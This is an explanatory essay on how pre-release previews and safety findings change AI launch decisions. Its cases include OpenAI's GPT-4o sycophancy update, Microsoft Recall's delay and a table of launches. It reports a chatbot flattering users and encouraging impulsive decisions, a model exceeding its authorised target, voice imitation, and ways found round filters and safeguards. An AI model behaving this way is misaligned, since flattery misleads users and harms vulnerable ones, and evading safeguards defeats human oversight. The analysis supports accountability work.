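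Delay can also do harm. Kalra and another RAND colleague, David Groves, estimated in 2017 that deploying self-driving cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers would save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The same could be true of a model that helps doctors or defenders. But releasing early on these grounds requires good evidence that the product is already better than what it replaces, and a preview with a control group is one of the few ways to get it.

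Speed is the hardest practical problem. The three phases of drug trials can take several years, while OpenAI was releasing a new flagship model about every two months in 2026. A regulator could keep up only if it approved a family of models once and then checked how each new model differed. China already requires clearance before a chatbot opens to the public, so approval is workable on some scale, although that system mainly tests the chatbot's output.

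OpenAI now favours shared safety checks, in which developers would show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds, according to a company post summarised in ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal did not specify the threshold or how to pass. Lehane also endorsed two California bills that would help create the outside examiners such a system needs. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent assessors, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence. Both had passed the legislature by 9 September.

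Three proposals in Congress would go further than the June 2026 executive order, but none had become law by early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) by the publication Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval because it would require companies to get permission before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer could not know in advance what requirements its model had to meet. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release about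 nine new flagship models in that time.

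## Deciding whether to launch: when preview findings changed the decision

A condition for wider access matters only if failing it changes what the developer does. Companies often write that a preview "informed" a launch, which could mean anything from a reworded menu to a cancelled product. It is more useful to ask what changed and how anyone outside the company can know.

### A scale of influence

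A finding can change one of six things:

1. **Nothing.** The developer launches as planned.
2. **A setting.** Staff change a number or a default, such as the maximum length of a conversation.
3. **A safeguard.** The developer adds or tightens something that blocks, checks or asks for confirmation.
4. **A feature.** The developer adds, removes or withholds something the product can do.
5. **The date.** The launch waits while the developer deals with the finding.
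6. **The launch itself.** The developer cancels the product, withdraws it or keeps it from the general public.

The list orders changes roughly by how much they burden the developer, not by how much protection they provide. For example, a classifier that stops an attack does more good than a month's delay in which nobody fixes anything.

Placing a case on the scale requires evidence that the finding came before the change, that someone in a position to know connects the two, and that no other explanation fits better. The GPT-5.6 preview in 2026 shows why other explanations matter. OpenAI opened the model to everyone after 13 days with partners, but on the first day it already planned general availability "in the coming weeks", and TechRadar's *OpenAI’s next ChatGPT-5.6 upgrade may be too powerful to launch* reported that the staggered rollout wasn't OpenAI's design. Partners may have changed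 some safeguards, but there is no sign that they changed the release date.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, acknowledges that the company overruled a warning from its testers.

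OpenAI refines a model by having it write answers, scoring them and training it to write more like those that score well. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery.

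The combined model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares them with everyone else, people seemed to like the model. Some of the expert staff who spent time talking to it said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

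Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They found that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version each day, a measure that OpenAI's product team watched closely. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

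The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, while three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss it. Both could be true if staff discussed the problem among themselves but nobody entered it in the formal review. In that case, a rule requiring testers to put their objections in writing would have helped OpenAI.

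A bigger A/B test would have made the mistake more likely by producing the same misleading result with more statistical confidence, because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. Test size probably wasn't the problem for rarer harms either. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the rate was similar in April, a test with about 4,300 users would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such person. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it could not have noticed them.

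Users complained immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt. Starting on Monday, it restored an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI therefore reversed one launch after complaints, but the chatbot remained sycophantic. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't prove that flattery caused the crises, but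 they are far more serious than the annoyance that led OpenAI to withdraw the update.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to measure sycophancy before launches, and it did so for GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the new default model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also trained the model directly to be less sycophantic.

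OpenAI was slower to test for related problems. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, introduced tests for emotional dependence on the chatbot and for replies to users with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran these tests on the August model only after launching it. That model gave acceptable answers in 51% of the emotional dependence cases and 27% of the mental health cases, compared with 98% and 93% for the October version. OpenAI chose cases that its models handled badly, so the August rates are weak evidence of how the model handled ordinary conversations. OpenAI had written in May that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its launch process, and it launched GPT-5 three months later without these tests.

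OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle changes, and it appears to have kept that promise. Its *Model Release Notes* record a small adjustment to the default personality on 22 January 2026, and *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* points readers to a system card for an update between major releases.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has run an opt-in test phase for ChatGPT's default model. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised ways for more users to test models before release, and the second said that "in some cases" it planned an "alpha" phase that interested users could join. AllMind (2025) described an opt-in "Codex Alpha" that autumn, but this was for the coding tool, and the writer who switched it on got no new model. The GPT-5.6 preview was by invitation and excluded ChatGPT. OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* stated that it was "not a broad self-service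 program". An opt-in group might not have caught the flattery anyway, since volunteers can enjoy praise too. It would help only if OpenAI asked them about more than their preferences.

The most important promise was to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results looked good. Outsiders can't verify that this promise is being kept, because a blocked update leaves no public trace. The closest evidence is from July 2026, when OpenAI paused internal access to a model for long tasks after it behaved in ways that existing tests had missed. However, that pause concerned control of the model rather than a personality that users enjoyed.

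Commercial pressure to please users has continued. TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* reported that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying users after people complained that GPT-5 was cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, with a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Microsoft's Recall

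Microsoft changed its plans for Recall before any customer had it. Recall takes frequent snapshots of a computer's screen so that the owner can later search for anything they have seen. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to release a preview on 18 June to everyone with a Copilot+ PC, part of its new line of computers with AI chips. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reverses Windows Recall* (2024), the security researcher Kevin Beaumont warned that an attacker could steal someone's entire history of computer use with a few lines of code.

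Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) records two sets of changes. On 7 June, the company switched the feature off by default, required users to prove their presence with a face, fingerprint or PIN, and encrypted the search index. On 13 June, it limited the preview to Windows Insiders, people who volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows.

This case meets all three requirements for evidence. The criticism came before the changes, Microsoft linked the changes to feedback, and no commercial motive explains the delay, because Recall was supposed to be the main attraction of the new computers. Axios' *Microsoft makes delayed AI Recall feature available* (2025) reported that Microsoft had to promote their speed and battery life instead. Microsoft's promise on 3 May to put security first probably made the criticism harder to ignore, but the promise alone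 had not stopped it from planning a broad release.

Microsoft said Insiders would get Recall "in the coming weeks", but they got it on 22 November, 157 days after the original date. In the meantime, Microsoft moved the snapshots into an isolated, encrypted part of the system and let users remove the feature entirely, according to Engadget's *Microsoft explains how it's tackling security and privacy for Recall*. Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024) adds that the test version was meant to skip screens showing passwords or card numbers. Microsoft also removed Recall by default from computers managed by an employer or school and offered Insiders rewards for finding security flaws.

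Microsoft released Recall generally on 25 April 2025, the same day OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) announced Recall's "general availability" but still labelled it "Recall (preview)".

Findings from the Insider preview seem to have had less effect than the criticism beforehand. In Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*, a tester found that the filter worked on two shopping sites but missed a card number typed into Notepad and a social security number in a loan form. After the general release, The Register's *Tested* (2025) found that the filter still failed in many cases. In GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* (2026), the security expert Alexander Hagenah said malware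 without special permissions could copy the snapshots as they passed through the computer's memory. The delay made Recall safer than the version Microsoft first planned, but did not settle whether it was safe enough.

Microsoft's critics had two advantages over OpenAI's testers. They described a specific attack that other experts could check, and they did it in public, so ignoring them would have quickly hurt the company. OpenAI's testers privately reported a feeling that conflicted with favourable numbers. Testers in that position can be more persuasive if they attach examples. The cereal cafe question took one user a minute to write, and ten similar conversations would have been hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

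### A launch date fixed before the tests

OpenAI set the May 2024 launch date for the original GPT-4o before it tested the finished model for catastrophic risks. A Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal quoted three people who said safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests. The staff completed them in one week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and one of the three complained that the company didn't yet know whether the model was safe to release.

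A member of OpenAI's testing team replied that a week was enough, though "squeezed". The team had rehearsed the tests in advance and agreed with the company's leaders to launch an earlier version, which had already been tested, if the results were alarming. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. The dates support the claim about multimedia features, since OpenAI kept outside red teamers at work until late June, after the launch but before any customer got the new voice mode.

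The fallback was a sensible precaution, but it meant that a bad result would have changed which version launched but not the launch date. Staff expected the model to pass, and nothing public suggests that it should have failed. As far as outsiders know, the tests changed nothing, which is normal when tests find no problem. Critics can reasonably complain that OpenAI left little room for a different decision. It also warned its internal safety advisers that they would have limited time to study the results.

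### Where the cases fall

In the last column of the table, "None" means that the case rests only on the developer's word.

| Case | Finding | What it changed | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, by March 2022 | Longer outputs hardly affected violations | Setting | None |
| DALL·E 2, 2022 | Biased pictures of people | Safeguard | None |
| Sydney in India, 2022 | Rude replies | Nothing | Forum posts |
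| Bing Chat, 2023 | Hostile replies in long sessions | Setting | Published conversations |
| Bard in the EU, 2023 | Gaps in privacy information | Date and settings | Irish regulator |
| Be My AI, 2023 | Blind users wanted faces described | Feature, as a plan | None |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | Absurd answers, after launch | Safeguards | Users' screenshots |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | No alarming result made public | Nothing | Staff interviews |
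| GPT-4o voice mode, 2024 | Model imitated a user's voice | Safeguard | None |
| Voice Engine, since 2024 | Risk of impersonation | Launch | None for the reason |
| Sora, 2024 | Ways round the filters | Safeguard | None |
| Recall, 2024 | Snapshots easy to steal | Date and safeguards | Security researchers |
| Operator, 2025 | 13 mistakes in 100 tasks | Safeguard | None |
| GPT-4o update, 2025: testers | Model felt wrong | Nothing | Staff interviews |
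| GPT-4o update, 2025: public | Flattery | Launch, withdrawn | Users' posts |
| Claude for Chrome, 2025 | 23.6% of attacks succeeded | Safeguards | None |
| Sora 2, 2025 | Videos of the dead and of studio characters | Safeguards | Families and studios |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Strong hacking ability | Launch | UK evaluators and partners |
| Fable 5, 2026 | A way round the safeguards | Launch, suspended | US government order |
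| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Weak points found by partners | Safeguards | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | "Critical" hacking ability | Date and a feature | None for the reason |

The eight cases marked "None" all involve changes to a setting, a safeguard or a feature. Outsiders rarely see such changes, because the developer makes them before the public has the product. The developer's account is still fairly good evidence that the fault existed, since a company gains little by inventing a fault in its own product, but it is weaker evidence that the remedy worked.

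Seven findings changed a launch or its date. In four of them, involving Bard, Recall, the GPT-4o update and Fable 5, pressure came from a regulator, researchers, users or a government. In the other three, the developer held back on its own, and each time the danger of hacking or faked voices was mainly to people who don't use the product. The table includes only cases that became public, so it can't show how typical these patterns are.

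### Why refusals to launch are hard to see

Most versions that developers decide not to launch never get a public name. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and dropped all but a handful before any user tried them. Some of the dropped versions may have failed a safety test, and others may have been worse at mathematics. Microsoft warns its Insiders that features they test may never be released more widely, and it has no duty to explain why it drops one.

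The decisions not to launch that become public are an unrepresentative sample. Meta's Movie Gen and Microsoft's VALL-E 2 are known because the companies published the research. A company may also publicize its decision to withhold a model, since being too dangerous to sell makes the model sound impressive. It has reason to keep quiet if the finding is embarrassing or would show attackers where to look. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested became public through court testimony.

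A developer can also decide not to launch for reasons other than safety, such as cost, as with Movie Gen, and a company that cancels an unprofitable product could just as easily cite safety. To judge the stated reason, outsiders would need to know what the developer had found and what it expected to earn.

### Records that would let an outsider judge

OpenAI's second account of the sycophancy episode is a good model for explaining a launch decision. In it, OpenAI gives dates, describes its checks and admits that it overruled its testers. Willison (2025), who had found the first statement "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. But developers usually write such accounts only after a public failure, so they don't cover launches that went well or never happened.

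Public databases have the same limit. The AI Incident Database, which stores The Register's test of Recall, collects reports of things that went wrong. A developer could fill the gap by keeping four records:

- **Findings and decisions, with dates.** If the details are sensitive, the developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the document, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. An auditor could check the original later.
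- **Overruled objections.** Each entry should include the tester's examples, the name of the person who decided and the reason.
- **Changes to published claims.** OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a new test inspired by the Hugging Face hack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Readers can see when that caveat arrived because the card has a dated change log.
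- **Versions stopped before release.** A yearly count, divided into those that were unsafe, too weak and too expensive, would show whether safety findings ever stop anything.

Companies may object that a count of abandoned versions would help rivals guess their plans. Publishing the count a year late would remove most of that risk, because at the 2026 pace of releases those models would be several generations old.
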